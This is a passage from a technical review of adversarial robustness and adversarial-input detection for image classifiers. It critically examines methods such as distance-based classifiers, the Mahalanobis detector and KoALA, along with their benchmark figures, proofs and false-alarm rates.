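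The centres must change as the network learns, but recomputing them over all of ImageNet after every step would take far too long, so Deep Nearest Centroids moves each centre slightly towards the mean of its current members. A batch of 256 images contains examples of only about 226 of the 1,000 classes on average, so the method also stores representations from earlier batches. Training takes about 5% longer than with a linear layer.

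On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 reached the following clean accuracy:

| Output | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear layer | 77.52% |
| 1 centre per class | 77.31% |
| 2 centres per class | 77.54% |
| 3 centres per class | 77.68% |
| 4 centres per class | 77.80% |

Accuracy is 0.21 points lower than with softmax when each class has one centre, and 0.28 points higher when it has four. Extra centres let a class contain several distinct kinds of image, and accuracy rises steadily with their number. But with 50,000 validation images, each figure has a standard error of almost 0.2 points, so the safest conclusion is that the two kinds of output perform about equally well.

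Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attributes this success to normalised features. The published code for Deep Nearest Centroids scales representations and centres to length one and compares them by cosine similarity. Without this scaling, differences in length can change which class is nearest. For example, with class centres at (10, 0) and (0, 2), an input at (3, 1) points mostly in the first centre's direction, so cosine similarity picks the first class. But the input is 7.1 from the first centre and only 3.2 from the second, so Euclidean distance picks the second class.

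Wang also argues that cosine similarity makes the method effectively a linear classifier, while true Euclidean classifiers fail on harder datasets. But using cosine similarity does not separate the two kinds of classifier. For vectors of length one, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\,a\cdot b$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity always choose the same class. The relevant difference is whether the vectors are normalised.

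DeepNCM, a network that classifies by Euclidean distance to running class means, is the example of failure. Wang describes a severe decline on CIFAR-100 but gives no figures. Wang and colleagues also call DeepNCM's results weak and blame its single mean per class, although their own ImageNet network lost only 0.21 points with one centre per class. Guerriero, Caputo and Mensink, in *DeepNCM*, instead report results comparable to those of softmax networks.

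Other evidence also suggests a modest drop in accuracy. With the unnormalised centre loss of 2019, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.9% to 71.9%. In *Normalized Conditional Mutual Information Surrogate Loss for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2026), four ResNets trained with a new loss scored 76.5% to 77.8% on CIFAR-100 when each image was assigned to the nearest class centroid, measured by KL divergence. A linear classifier fitted to the same networks scored 0.3 to 0.6 points higher. Ordinary cross-entropy networks scored 0.4 to 1.0 points lower than the centroid method, so the training loss mattered at least as much as the classification rule.

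### Wang's comparison on ResNet-34

Wang makes the most direct recent claim that the distance rule is itself more robust. Wang trained a ResNet-34 adapted to CIFAR-10 once with a linear output layer and once with plain Euclidean distances, both times without adversarial training. Under Auto-PGD, the linear version's accuracy collapsed at a very small $\ell_\infty$ perturbation, while the distance version's stayed high.

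The explanation compares how much one class score changes, as a fraction of its original value, when an attack moves the representation $h$ by $\delta$. For a linear score with weight vector $w$,

$$S_{\text{lin}}=\frac{|\delta\cdot w|}{|h\cdot w|}=\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert\,|\cos\gamma|}{\lVert h\rVert\,|\cos\theta|},$$

where $\gamma$ is the angle between $\delta$ and $w$, and $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $w$. For a distance to a centre $\mu$,

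$$S_{\text{dist}}=\frac{\big|\,\lVert h+\delta-\mu\rVert-\lVert h-\mu\rVert\,\big|}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\lVert h-\mu\rVert}.$$

If $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $\mu$, then $\lVert h-\mu\rVert$ is at least $\lVert h\rVert\sin\varphi$. The linear score is therefore at least as sensitive whenever

$$|\cos\theta|\le|\cos\gamma|\,\sin\varphi .$$

Random directions in a space with hundreds of coordinates are almost perpendicular, so $\cos\theta$ is tiny and $\sin\varphi$ is close to 1. The condition then nearly always holds if the attack moves $h$ roughly along $w$.

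Real representations are not random, so Wang measured them on ImageNet. In a ResNet-50 with a linear layer, the angle between an image's representation and a class's weights averaged 66.8 degrees for the image's own class and 90.0 degrees for other classes. In a ResNet-50 trained with distances, the averages were 74.3 and 101.3 degrees. At the average own-class angles, the condition holds if $\delta$ is within about 66 degrees of $w$. For other classes, the condition holds almost automatically because their linear scores are close to zero, so any change is relatively large.

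### Relative changes and labels

A label depends on which score is largest, and therefore on the differences between scores. The relative change in a single score can be made large or small without affecting any label.

Suppose class A has its centre at (4, 1), class B has its centre at (1, 4), and an attack moves a representation from (3, 2) to (2.7, 2.3). The distance to A's centre rises by 30%, from 1.41 to 1.84. Because the two centres are equally far from the origin, a linear layer with the centres as weights and no biases gives every point the same label as classifying by distance. The attack lowers this layer's score for A by 6%, from 14 to 13.1. Subtracting (2.5, 2.5) from both weight vectors changes no labels, but the same attack then lowers A's score by 60%, from 1.5 to 0.6.

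| Rule | A's score before | A's score after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | 1.41 | 1.84 | 30% |
| Linear, centres as weights | 14 | 13.1 | 6% |
| Linear, shifted weights | 1.5 | 0.6 | 60% |

All three rules switch from A to B at the same boundary, so they are equally easy to attack. By Wang's measure, though, one linear rule is much less sensitive than the distance rule, and the other is much more sensitive.

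A better comparison would measure how far the representation must move to reach each boundary. For a linear layer with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, that distance is

$$\frac{\big|(w_A-w_B)\cdot h+b_A-b_B\big|}{\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert}.$$

The nearest-centre rule is linear too, so the same formula applies to it with the centres as weights and $-\tfrac12\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$ as biases. Either boundary can be further away, depending on the image. The theory was supposed to explain the effect on the predicted class, but Wang acknowledges in the limitations that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves that effect open.

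The ResNet-34 result is still unexplained. Training is an obvious possible cause, because Wang trained the two networks separately and their representations could respond differently to the same change in pixels. Weak gradients could also have made the attack fail. The experiment used only Auto-PGD, and the more careful attacks described below tested a different method. Labelling the same attacked images by both rules in one network would separate the effect of the rule from the effect of training. Attacking the difference between the two smallest distances would help rule out a failed attack.

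### Hybrid prototypes

Wang does not recommend the plain distance rule, which reportedly separates classes too poorly when there are many of them. The proposed method keeps an existing network, including its linear layer, and adds a second classifier that works on a whole batch of images.

1. The method stores a centre for each class, averaged over training images with their true labels. During training, each batch moves these centres slightly.
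2. The original linear layer labels every image in the current batch. For each class, the method averages the representations of the images that received that label. This gives a second, temporary set of centres.
3. A learned linear map, the mixer, combines each class's stored and temporary centres into one hybrid prototype.
4. Each image gets the label of the nearest hybrid prototype, by Euclidean distance.

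An image's label can therefore depend on which other images are in its batch. It also depends heavily on the image's own softmax label. Fine-tuning used batches of 64, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least 936 of the temporary centres for each batch are empty. The formula turns these into zero vectors. If an image is the only one in its batch with its softmax label, the temporary centre for that class is the image's own representation. Wang reports no test in which images are classified one at a time.

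The second step also obstructs attacks. A predicted label either stays the same or changes abruptly, so it gives no useful gradient. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the output from the hard label and the gradient from the smooth softmax probabilities. That gradient may mislead an attacker who follows it, and a small step can suddenly change the prototypes.

### Evaluation with surrogate models

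Attacks on the original linear layer showed that the apparent robustness in preliminary experiments with temporary centres alone was an artefact. Wang therefore tests the real system on images computed by attacking two substitutes: the linear layer, and a smooth copy of the whole method that uses softmax probabilities instead of hard labels. Wang also runs the gradient-free Square Attack on the real system.

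The experiments are a serious attempt to rule out false robustness, but they used little computation. The gradient attacks ran for 40 steps instead of the standard 100. The CIFAR tests used a quarter of the test images, and the ImageNet tests used 5,000 images.

The scoring may also be lenient. The paper defines the worst case as the lowest accuracy under any single attack in the suite, whereas AutoAttack normally counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each succeeded on 30% of the images, and both succeeded on 25%, accuracy would be 70% by the paper's definition and 65% by AutoAttack's. The difference could be larger for the hybrid method than for an ordinary network, because its two substitutes may fail on different images.

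Wang applied the method to networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarially trained models. Wang kept their existing layers frozen and adversarially fine-tuned the new classifier for one pass through the data on CIFAR-10 and two on the other datasets. The $\ell_\infty$ attack limit was 8/255 on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network (RobustBench rank) | Clean, original | Clean, hybrid | Attacked, original | Attacked, hybrid |
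|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 (1) | 93.7% | 91.9% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 (5) | 93.4% | 92.0% | 71.3% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 (9) | 92.9% | 91.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16 (43) | 85.3% | 82.8% | 58.0% | 63.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 (1) | 73.6% | 73.6% | 42.7% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 (4) | 73.1% | 72.9% | 38.6% | 39.4% |
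| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34-20 (17) | 65.9% | 65.9% | 31.5% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L (1) | 78.5% | 78.0% | 58.3% | 60.6% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L (6) | 77.8% | 76.1% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-T (16) | 72.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% | 49.6% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B (26) | 68.0% | 67.7% | 33.0% | 35.7% |

Adversarial accuracy rose in all eleven cases, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is about ten images out of 2,500. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, clean accuracy fell in every case. For the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, the hybrid method has higher overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of inputs are attacked.

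### What explains the gains

Freezing the existing layers rules out one explanation, since the representations cannot have become more robust. The remaining differences all lie in the new classifier, and Wang removed its parts one at a time on the ImageNet Swin-L:

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear layer | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full hybrid method | 78.0% | 60.6% |
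| Without stored centres | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the learned mixer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Distance rule alone | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Hybrid method with inner products | 73.1% | 55.3% |

The distance rule alone made the network 3.2 points less robust. This seems to conflict with the claim that Euclidean distance is inherently more robust, although Wang attributes the failure to the large number of classes. Most of the gain appears only when the stored centres, the mixer and the distance rule are combined.

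The last row seems to favour distance over inner products, but it isn't a fair comparison. Inner products give the same classification as Euclidean distance only after subtracting half the squared length of each prototype. If the inner-product version omits that term, its class boundaries shift, which might explain why it loses five points even on unaltered images.

Wang compares the hybrid classifier after adversarial fine-tuning with the original layer, which received none. Wang does not test an ordinary linear layer with the same fine-tuning, so some of the improvement might come from the extra training. The small losses of clean accuracy would fit that explanation.

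Imperfect attacks could also account for some of the measured gains in robustness. On CIFAR-100, replacing the WideResNet-28-10's linear layer with a plain distance rule raised accuracy by 4.6 points under the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD. The full hybrid method gained only 0.8 points on the same network under the complete set of attacks. The simpler rule is unlikely to be so much better, so testing it with a single attack probably overstates its robustness. The hybrid method's gains, mostly around two points, are small enough that an attack using a slightly better substitute model could erase them.

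### Training hidden layers for separated clusters

All of these methods shape only the last representation. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, a study first posted in 2025, control the clusters at every hidden layer. They train one layer at a time, freeze it, and move on to the next. Each layer minimises

$$\left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}}-\alpha\right|+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}},$$

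where the two distances are mean squared distances between representations of different classes and of the same class. The cross-entropy term uses a temporary random linear classifier, which is discarded afterwards. A final linear classifier gives the label, so the clusters affect training but not the decision rule.

The target ratio $\alpha$ is only slightly above 1, although Ren and colleagues describe the resulting classes as compact and well separated. A ratio of 1.1, which they use in a simplified experiment, would put the centres of two equally wide clusters less than half a cluster radius apart. Under neural collapse, by contrast, the ratio grows without limit. Any benefit here comes from controlling the spread of the classes rather than minimising it.

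The main experiments used a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Training the network to classify by distance gave similar accuracy on unaltered images to ordinary training. Under FGSM and random noise, the distance-trained network's accuracy fell more slowly as the changes grew, and its deeper layers were more robust than its early ones. By contrast, Asadi and colleagues found that cluster labels became less reliable with depth in ordinary networks.

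Single-step FGSM and random noise are too weak to establish robustness. A separate illustration with only the digits 0 and 1 used FGSM at 0.15, which is about 19/255 if the pixels ran from −1 to 1 as in the main experiments. The classes stayed in recognisable clusters, but the boundary between them became crowded. The network's tanh units flatten out for large inputs, which can shrink gradients and make a single-step attack less effective. The 2018 Max-Mahalanobis network kept 91% accuracy under FGSM at 10/255 but almost none under targeted PGD at 8/255, so iterative attacks are the obvious next test for this method.

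## Experiments on detecting adversarial inputs

A detector has an easier task than the relabelling systems and distance-trained networks described so far, because it only has to recognize that something is wrong with an input. With class clusters, an input is suspect if it lies unusually far from every cluster or if two rules for assigning its label disagree. To check for the first condition, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses a credibility score, and Sun and colleagues use a similarity threshold.

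### How an attack can avoid both warning signs

In the earlier two-class example, class A has centre (4, 1) and softmax weights (2, 0), and class B has centre (1, 4) and weights (0, 1). An attacker starts with an image whose representation is at B's centre and wants the softmax classifier to label it A. The table shows three places where the representation could end up.

| End point | Softmax label | Nearest centre | Distance to that centre | Warning sign |
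|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | A | B | 1.41 | The labels disagree |
| (12, 2) | A | A | 8.06 | Far from both clusters |
| (4, 1) | A | A | 0 | None |

At the third end point, the image's representation is exactly at the centre of class A. A distance-based detector would score it as more typical of A than almost any real example, and both labelling rules assign it to A. A real image of A could have the same representation, so no detector that uses only this layer can tell the two apart.

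Su and colleagues found that softmax-only attacks are rarely so precise. A detector can therefore check for leftover differences in the last layer, or for layers where the image's representation has moved less.

### The Mahalanobis detector

The best-known distance detector comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It works with an ordinary trained network without changing its weights.

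1. At each chosen layer, the detector averages every channel over the positions in the image, which makes the representation much shorter. It then computes the class centres $\mu_c^l$ and a single covariance matrix for all classes together:
$$\Sigma_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\big(h_l(x_i)-\mu_c^l\big)\big(h_l(x_i)-\mu_c^l\big)^{\top}.$$

2. For a new image, it finds the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance. It then changes the image slightly to reduce that distance further. This tends to help normal images more than abnormal ones, so the two groups become easier to separate.

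3. The changed image's score $M_l(x)$ is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class centre. The highest possible score is zero, which an image gets by sitting on any class centre, right or wrong.

4. It adds up the layers' scores as $\sum_l\alpha_l M_l(x)$. A logistic regression chooses the weights $\alpha_l$ from examples of clean and attacked images.

The fourth step gives the detector prior knowledge of an attack. The original experiments used 10% of the test images to train the regression and the rest for evaluation. One version was trained on the attack it later had to detect, and another only on FGSM. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet.

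| Dataset | Attack | ResNet, same attack | ResNet, FGSM only | DenseNet, same attack | DenseNet, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 91.6 | 78.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner | 95.8 | 93.9 | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | BIM | 96.9 | 96.4 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeepFool | 85.3 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini-Wagner | 91.8 | 91.0 | 87.1 | 86.2 |
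| SVHN | BIM | 97.2 | 95.4 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| SVHN | DeepFool | 95.7 | 72.2 | 95.1 | 93.5 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner | 92.2 | 86.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The AUROC against FGSM was above 99.6% in every case. The published table doesn't list perturbation sizes, so these scores may partly reflect large perturbations that are easy to detect.

Training the detector on FGSM instead of the attack it was tested on reduced AUROC most for DeepFool on the ResNets. On SVHN, it fell from 95.7% to 72.2%, which is closer to chance (50%) than to the original result. The DenseNets lost at most two points. DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, so its images probably leave a different pattern across the layers than FGSM images do, but that does not explain why only the ResNets had a large drop.

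An older detector in the same comparison, which combined the density of nearby training images with the softmax confidence, did badly on an attack it was not trained on. When trained on FGSM, it had an AUROC of 3.1% against BIM for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, so it almost always rated an attacked image as less suspicious than a clean one.

The introduction to the 2018 paper also reports that the Mahalanobis detector catches 95.8% of Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10 when it accepts 95% of clean ones. This looks like a mislabelled AUROC, because the results table lists 95.84 as the AUROC. The two measures can differ widely. In the same paper, a detector using the last-layer score had an AUROC of 93.9% for separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but it caught only 54.5% of the house numbers at a false alarm rate of 5%.

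### Why the distance works without class information

The detector's design suggests that attacked images stand out because they fit no class well. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested this by ignoring class labels, fitting one Gaussian to all the training representations and measuring the Mahalanobis distance to its mean.

The version without classes detected attacks about as well as the original. When the regression was trained on the attack it had to detect, this version's AUROC was within three points of the original's in 23 of 24 combinations of two architectures, three datasets and four attacks. The exception was DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where AUROC fell from 85.3% to 73.5%. When the regression was trained only on FGSM, the version without classes did better than the original on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, with an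 AUROC of 86.2% against the original's 80.6% for DeepFool.

To explain this, Kamoi and Kobayashi split the distance into separate directions. If $y_i$ is the displacement along the $i$th principal direction of the data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance there, the squared distance is

$$\sum_i\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

A displacement of 2 along a direction with variance 4 adds 1 to the sum, while a displacement of 0.5 along a direction with variance 0.01 adds 25. The sum therefore depends heavily on directions in which normal images hardly vary.

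In the last layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the low-variance directions are nearly useless for classification. A linear classifier reached 94.1% accuracy using only the nine directions of largest variance, but 20.5% using the other 503, when guessing would give 10%. FGSM images still spread out more than clean images in those 503 directions, and a detector that ignored the top nine worked about as well as one that used all 512.

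This helps explain how a detector can catch an image that has moved into the wrong cluster. The image may look normal for that cluster in the nine directions that determine its class but abnormal in the others. An attack that targets only the softmax output is not optimized to correct those other directions, but an attacker who knows about the detector can correct them too, as adaptive attacks on distance detectors do.

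The 2018 results are weak evidence that class clusters reveal attacks, because most of the benefit comes from measuring how unusual a representation is, with or without clusters.

### Confusion with JPEG compression

If unusual values in minor directions trigger detection, harmless image processing might trigger it too. The setup that Kamoi and Kobayashi took from the original detector counts images with random noise as normal, which guards against false alarms from noise. It does not cover JPEG compression, which affects a large share of the photographs online.

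*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes an attack carried out during a competition on fake faces. The team generated 1,002 faces and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD at 2/255, so that 12 deepfake detectors would classify them as real photographs. The attack simulated JPEG compression at every step so that its changes would survive compression.

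They then tried to detect their own adversarial images with Mahalanobis distances. For each of two deepfake detectors, they fitted one Gaussian to the last hidden layer's activations on real faces and another to its activations on unattacked fakes. They scored each image by its distance to the closer class.

| Deepfake detector | AUROC, attacked against all others | Against real JPEGs, quality 60 | Against real JPEGs, quality 80 |
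|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP+DINOv2 | 0.515 | 0.022 | 0.182 |
| ForAda | 0.427 | 0.010 | 0.072 |

An AUROC of 0.022 means that when a compressed real face was paired with an attacked fake, the real face was further from the clusters about 98% of the time. Any threshold that caught many attacks would also flag nearly all of these compressed photographs. The ForAda result is less surprising because ForAda was not among the attack's 12 targets. But SigLIP+DINOv2 was a target, and the attack fooled it 96.9% of the time.

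Adding more layers worked in a pilot but failed on the full competition set. In the pilot, which had 100 images in each of four categories, Kim and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the distances from five layers of a DINOv2 network, as in the 2018 detector. The AUROC was 1.000 against real faces, unattacked fakes and compressed faces. On the full set of 24,404 images, with Gaussians refitted to the larger collection, the system flagged nothing. It also missed all 1,002 of the team's own attacked images.

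Kim and colleagues attribute the 6.75-fold increase in average distance to the larger collection's broader covariance. But a broader covariance should make distances smaller, since the distance divides by the spread. The pilot's small sample may be a better explanation. A few hundred images are too few to estimate the covariance of a long representation reliably, so the team used an estimator that pulls the covariance matrix towards a spherical one. This increases the estimated spread in narrow directions and so reduces distances along them. With more images, the estimator pulls less and the distances grow.

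The 0% figure is partly due to a decision boundary that no longer matched the distances, which is fixable in principle. But none of five attempted fixes, including rescaling the features, caught more than 4.4% of the attacked images. A perfect score on a few hundred images was a very poor predictor of performance on a large mixed collection.

### KoALA: an alarm when two cluster labels disagree

Most detectors that rely on disagreement compare a cluster label with the softmax label. *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025, revised 2026) instead compares two cluster labels from the last hidden layer. Li and Shoukry reason that an attacker with a limited budget must change either many coordinates slightly or a few coordinates a lot, and that a suitable pair of distance measures will catch either kind of change.

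KoALA first normalises each representation $p$ so that its coordinates are positive and sum to one. Each class has a prototype $c_k$ in the same space, usually its class centre. The first label goes to the prototype with the smallest KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(c_k\Vert p)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}c_{k,i}\log\frac{c_{k,i}}{p_i}.$$

The second goes to the prototype from which the fewest coordinates differ noticeably:

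$$L_0(c_k,p)=\#\Big\{i:\ |c_{k,i}-p_i|>\tau\cdot\tfrac1d\textstyle\sum_j|c_{k,j}-p_j|\Big\},$$

with $\tau=0.75$. A coordinate counts if its difference exceeds three quarters of the average difference for that prototype. If the two labels agree, KoALA outputs the shared label. If they disagree, it raises an alarm and gives no label.

Suppose there are four coordinates, class A's prototype is (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and class B's is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). An attack moves an image of class A to (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3). The KL divergence is 0.167 from A and 0.086 from B, so the label based on KL divergence is B. Only two coordinates differ noticeably from A, while all four differ from B, so the label based on the number of differing coordinates is A. KoALA flags the image as adversarial because the two labels disagree.

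The count can be misleading close to a prototype. A clean image at (0.38, 0.31, 0.20, 0.11) is very close to A, with a KL divergence of 0.001 against 0.417 for B. But three of its tiny differences from A exceed three quarters of their average, while only two of its large differences from B exceed three quarters of theirs. B is therefore selected for its lower count, and KoALA raises a false alarm. This happens because the threshold scales with the average, so the count measures how evenly the differences are spread, regardless of their size.

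This rule works poorly on an ordinary network. Before fine-tuning, KoALA accepted and correctly labelled only 5.26% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Li and Shoukry therefore fine-tune the network on clean images, with a loss that moves each image closer to its own prototype by both measures and away from the other prototypes. The detector adds little computation, raising the time for a batch of 128 images from 0.27 to 0.32 seconds on a ResNet-18.

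### The theorem and its assumptions

Li and Shoukry state that, under four assumptions, no attack can make both labels choose the same wrong class if the two prototypes differ enough in at least one coordinate:

- Representations and prototypes have positive coordinates that sum to one.
- The attack changes the representation by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$.
- No coordinate changes by more than 3/16 of its original value.
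- Both labels are correct on the clean image.

The argument combines two requirements on the attacker. Let $p^*$ be the clean representation, $c^*$ the true prototype and $\hat c$ the wrong one. To change the KL label, the attack supposedly needs

$$\sum_i(\hat c_i-c_i^*)\frac{\delta_i}{p_i^*}>\mathrm{KL}(\hat c\Vert p^*)-\mathrm{KL}(c^*\Vert p^*),$$

so it has to move far enough towards the wrong prototype. To change the count label, it has to move a minimum number of coordinates across their thresholds. If the second requirement uses up too much of the budget $\epsilon$, not enough remains for the first. At least one label then stays correct, and the user gets either an alarm or the right class.

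The assumptions are more demanding than they look. The budget $\epsilon$ limits the change in the representation, whereas an attack budget of 2/255 limits the change in the pixels, and a deep network can greatly magnify a small pixel change. The third assumption, which Li and Shoukry call mild, is that the attack turns the normalised representation by at most about 11 degrees. Mikriukov and colleagues measured turns of about 78 degrees in late layers under PGD, although they used unnormalised representations and different networks. The proof also lets the threshold $\tau$ depend on the case, but the detector uses 0.75 for every image.

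The printed proof also has gaps. Both prototypes sum to one, so some coordinates of $\hat c-c^*$ must be negative, but the derivation of the KL requirement treats them all as positive. For a counterexample, take $c^*=(0.7,\,0.3)$ and $\hat c=(0.865,\,0.135)$, and let an attack move the representation from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.7875, 0.2125). The KL label changes even though the left side of the inequality is only 0.0330 and the right side is 0.0338. The count requirement is also too strict. One coordinate can stop counting against the wrong class and start counting against the right one, so the attacker may need only half as many coordinates as the proof assumes.

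The published argument has two gaps, so it doesn't establish the "mathematical certainty" that Li and Shoukry claim for detection. A somewhat larger safety margin would probably fix the first gap, and neither gap proves the conclusion false.

### Inputs that meet the conditions and inputs that do not

Li and Shoukry tested the theorem on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on CLIP with Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and its prototypes come from text such as "a photo of" followed by the class name. For each network, Li and Shoukry split 5,000 test images by whether they met the theorem's conditions, and attacked all of them with PGD.

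| Network | PGD size | Images that meet the conditions | Recall on them | Recall on the rest | Precision on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2/255 | 3,345 | 100% | 42% | 73% |
| ResNet-18 | 4/255 | 2,967 | 100% | 45% | 78% |
| CLIP | 2/255 | 510 | 100% | 84% | 63% |
| CLIP | 4/255 | 556 | 100% | 80% | 62% |

No attack succeeded on the compliant images, which supports the theorem's conclusion despite the gaps in its proof. The absence of false alarms on these images is weaker evidence, because the fourth assumption already requires both labels to be correct on the clean image.

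The guarantee covers two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 but only a tenth of the Tiny-ImageNet images. It is also hard to use in practice, because its conditions refer to the clean representation and the attack's target class, and somebody inspecting a suspicious image knows neither. More CLIP images meet the conditions as the attack size grows, although a stronger attack should make the conditions harder to meet. The choice of images may therefore depend partly on where the attacks happened to end up.

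### Three different detection figures for KoALA

The abstract reports a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 on CIFAR-10. Those figures belong to an extended version, KoALA+, at 2/255. KoALA+ appends an identity code for each class to the prototypes, trains a small extra output to reproduce it, and adds a third label based on cosine similarity. The basic method with two labels scores lower:

| Method | PGD size | Precision, CIFAR-10 | Recall, CIFAR-10 | Precision, Tiny-ImageNet | Recall, Tiny-ImageNet |
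|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoALA | 2/255 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| KoALA | 4/255 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| KoALA+ | 2/255 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| KoALA+ | 4/255 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The abstract's Tiny-ImageNet recall of 0.94 matches the row for a variant that adds cosine similarity but no identity code, not the KoALA+ row. That variant has a precision of 0.68.

A later comparison with other detectors reports much lower detection rates for the same attack size on CIFAR-10. KoALA+ detects 71.3% of PGD images, 73.5% of FGSM images and 68.8% of Carlini-Wagner images, while the basic method detects between 64% and 66% of each.

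The two experiments' results differ mainly because they count different things. The recall table counts an attacked image as a success if KoALA raises an alarm or labels the image correctly without one. The comparison counts only alarms, and only for images that KoALA accepted before the attack. If a detector flags 71 of 100 attacked images and labels 26 of the others correctly, its recall is 97% by the first definition and its detection rate is 71% by the second.

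The first definition makes sense for a whole system, since a correctly labelled image does no harm, but it also counts attacks that failed on their own as the detector's successes. Li and Shoukry's unmodified ResNet-18 had 95.2% accuracy on clean images and kept 45.5% under PGD at 2/255. Under the same definitions, a detector that never raises an alarm, paired with that network, would have a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.90.

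The 45.5% is suspicious. The unmodified network also kept 32% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, an attack that normally reduces an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero. If the attacks were weaker than usual, all of KoALA's recall figures are too high.

KoALA+ was more consistent than the other two detectors, but again not a clear winner. Feature Squeezing, which compares the network's outputs before and after simplifying the image, caught all the PGD images but only 5% of the FGSM images. MagNet, which uses a separate network to reconstruct the image, caught none of the PGD images but 72% of the Carlini-Wagner images, more than KoALA+ did.

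Frequent disagreement can also be a sign of a broken classifier. On Tiny-ImageNet, the variant with 0.94 recall kept only 14.9% adversarial accuracy under PGD at 2/255. Li and Shoukry suggest that the attack pushed images to places where all three rules gave nearly random labels, which rarely match when there are so many classes. The disagreement exposes attacks, but the system can rarely label an attacked image correctly.

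### False alarms when attacks are rare

KoALA's precision was measured on a test set in which half the images were attacked, but attacks would be far less common in most applications. Its false alarm rate can be estimated from its precision and recall. With 100 attacked and 100 clean images, a recall of 0.97 gives 97 correct alarms. If 96% of all alarms are correct, about 4 are false, so the false alarm rate is about 4%.

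If 1% of inputs are attacked, then 10,000 inputs include 100 attacked ones, and the detector catches 97 of them. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 clean inputs, which is about 400. So only 97 of about 500 alarms are correct, or about one in five.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is attacked, the recall is $R$ and the false alarm rate is $F$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are correct}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)F}.$$

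| Share of inputs attacked | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

For half the alarms to be correct when 1% of inputs are attacked, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1%.

This calculation favours KoALA+ because it counts every success in the recall table as an alarm. In the comparison with other detectors, KoALA+ flagged 71% of PGD images and had a clean accuracy of 87%, so it flagged or mislabelled 13% of clean images. If all of those were false alarms and 1% of inputs were adversarial, about one alarm in nineteen would be correct. On Tiny-ImageNet, the basic method flagged or mislabelled 44% of clean images.

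A high share of false alarms is tolerable if each alarm is easy to handle, for instance by asking a person to look at the picture, but it is a serious problem if every alarm stops a vehicle or blocks a customer.

### A 2026 comparison with the Mahalanobis detector

In October 2026, Kaul, Babar and colleagues compared a new detector with the Mahalanobis method in *Provable Adversarial Detection*. Their detector also looks for disagreement, but between neighbourhoods instead of labels. It places each image in two spaces, the network's usual representation and one containing the image's pixels after rounding to prime numbers. For example, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, and a secret bit determines whether it is rounded to 0.37 or 0.41. An attack should disturb the image's neighbourhood differently in the two spaces. The detector measures this mismatch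 among nearby training images and among k-means cluster centres, and a trained classifier then determines whether to raise an alarm.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the share of images correctly sorted into clean and attacked was as follows:

| Attack | Kaul and colleagues | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 97.9% | 68.9% |
| PGD | 97.8% | 91.3% |
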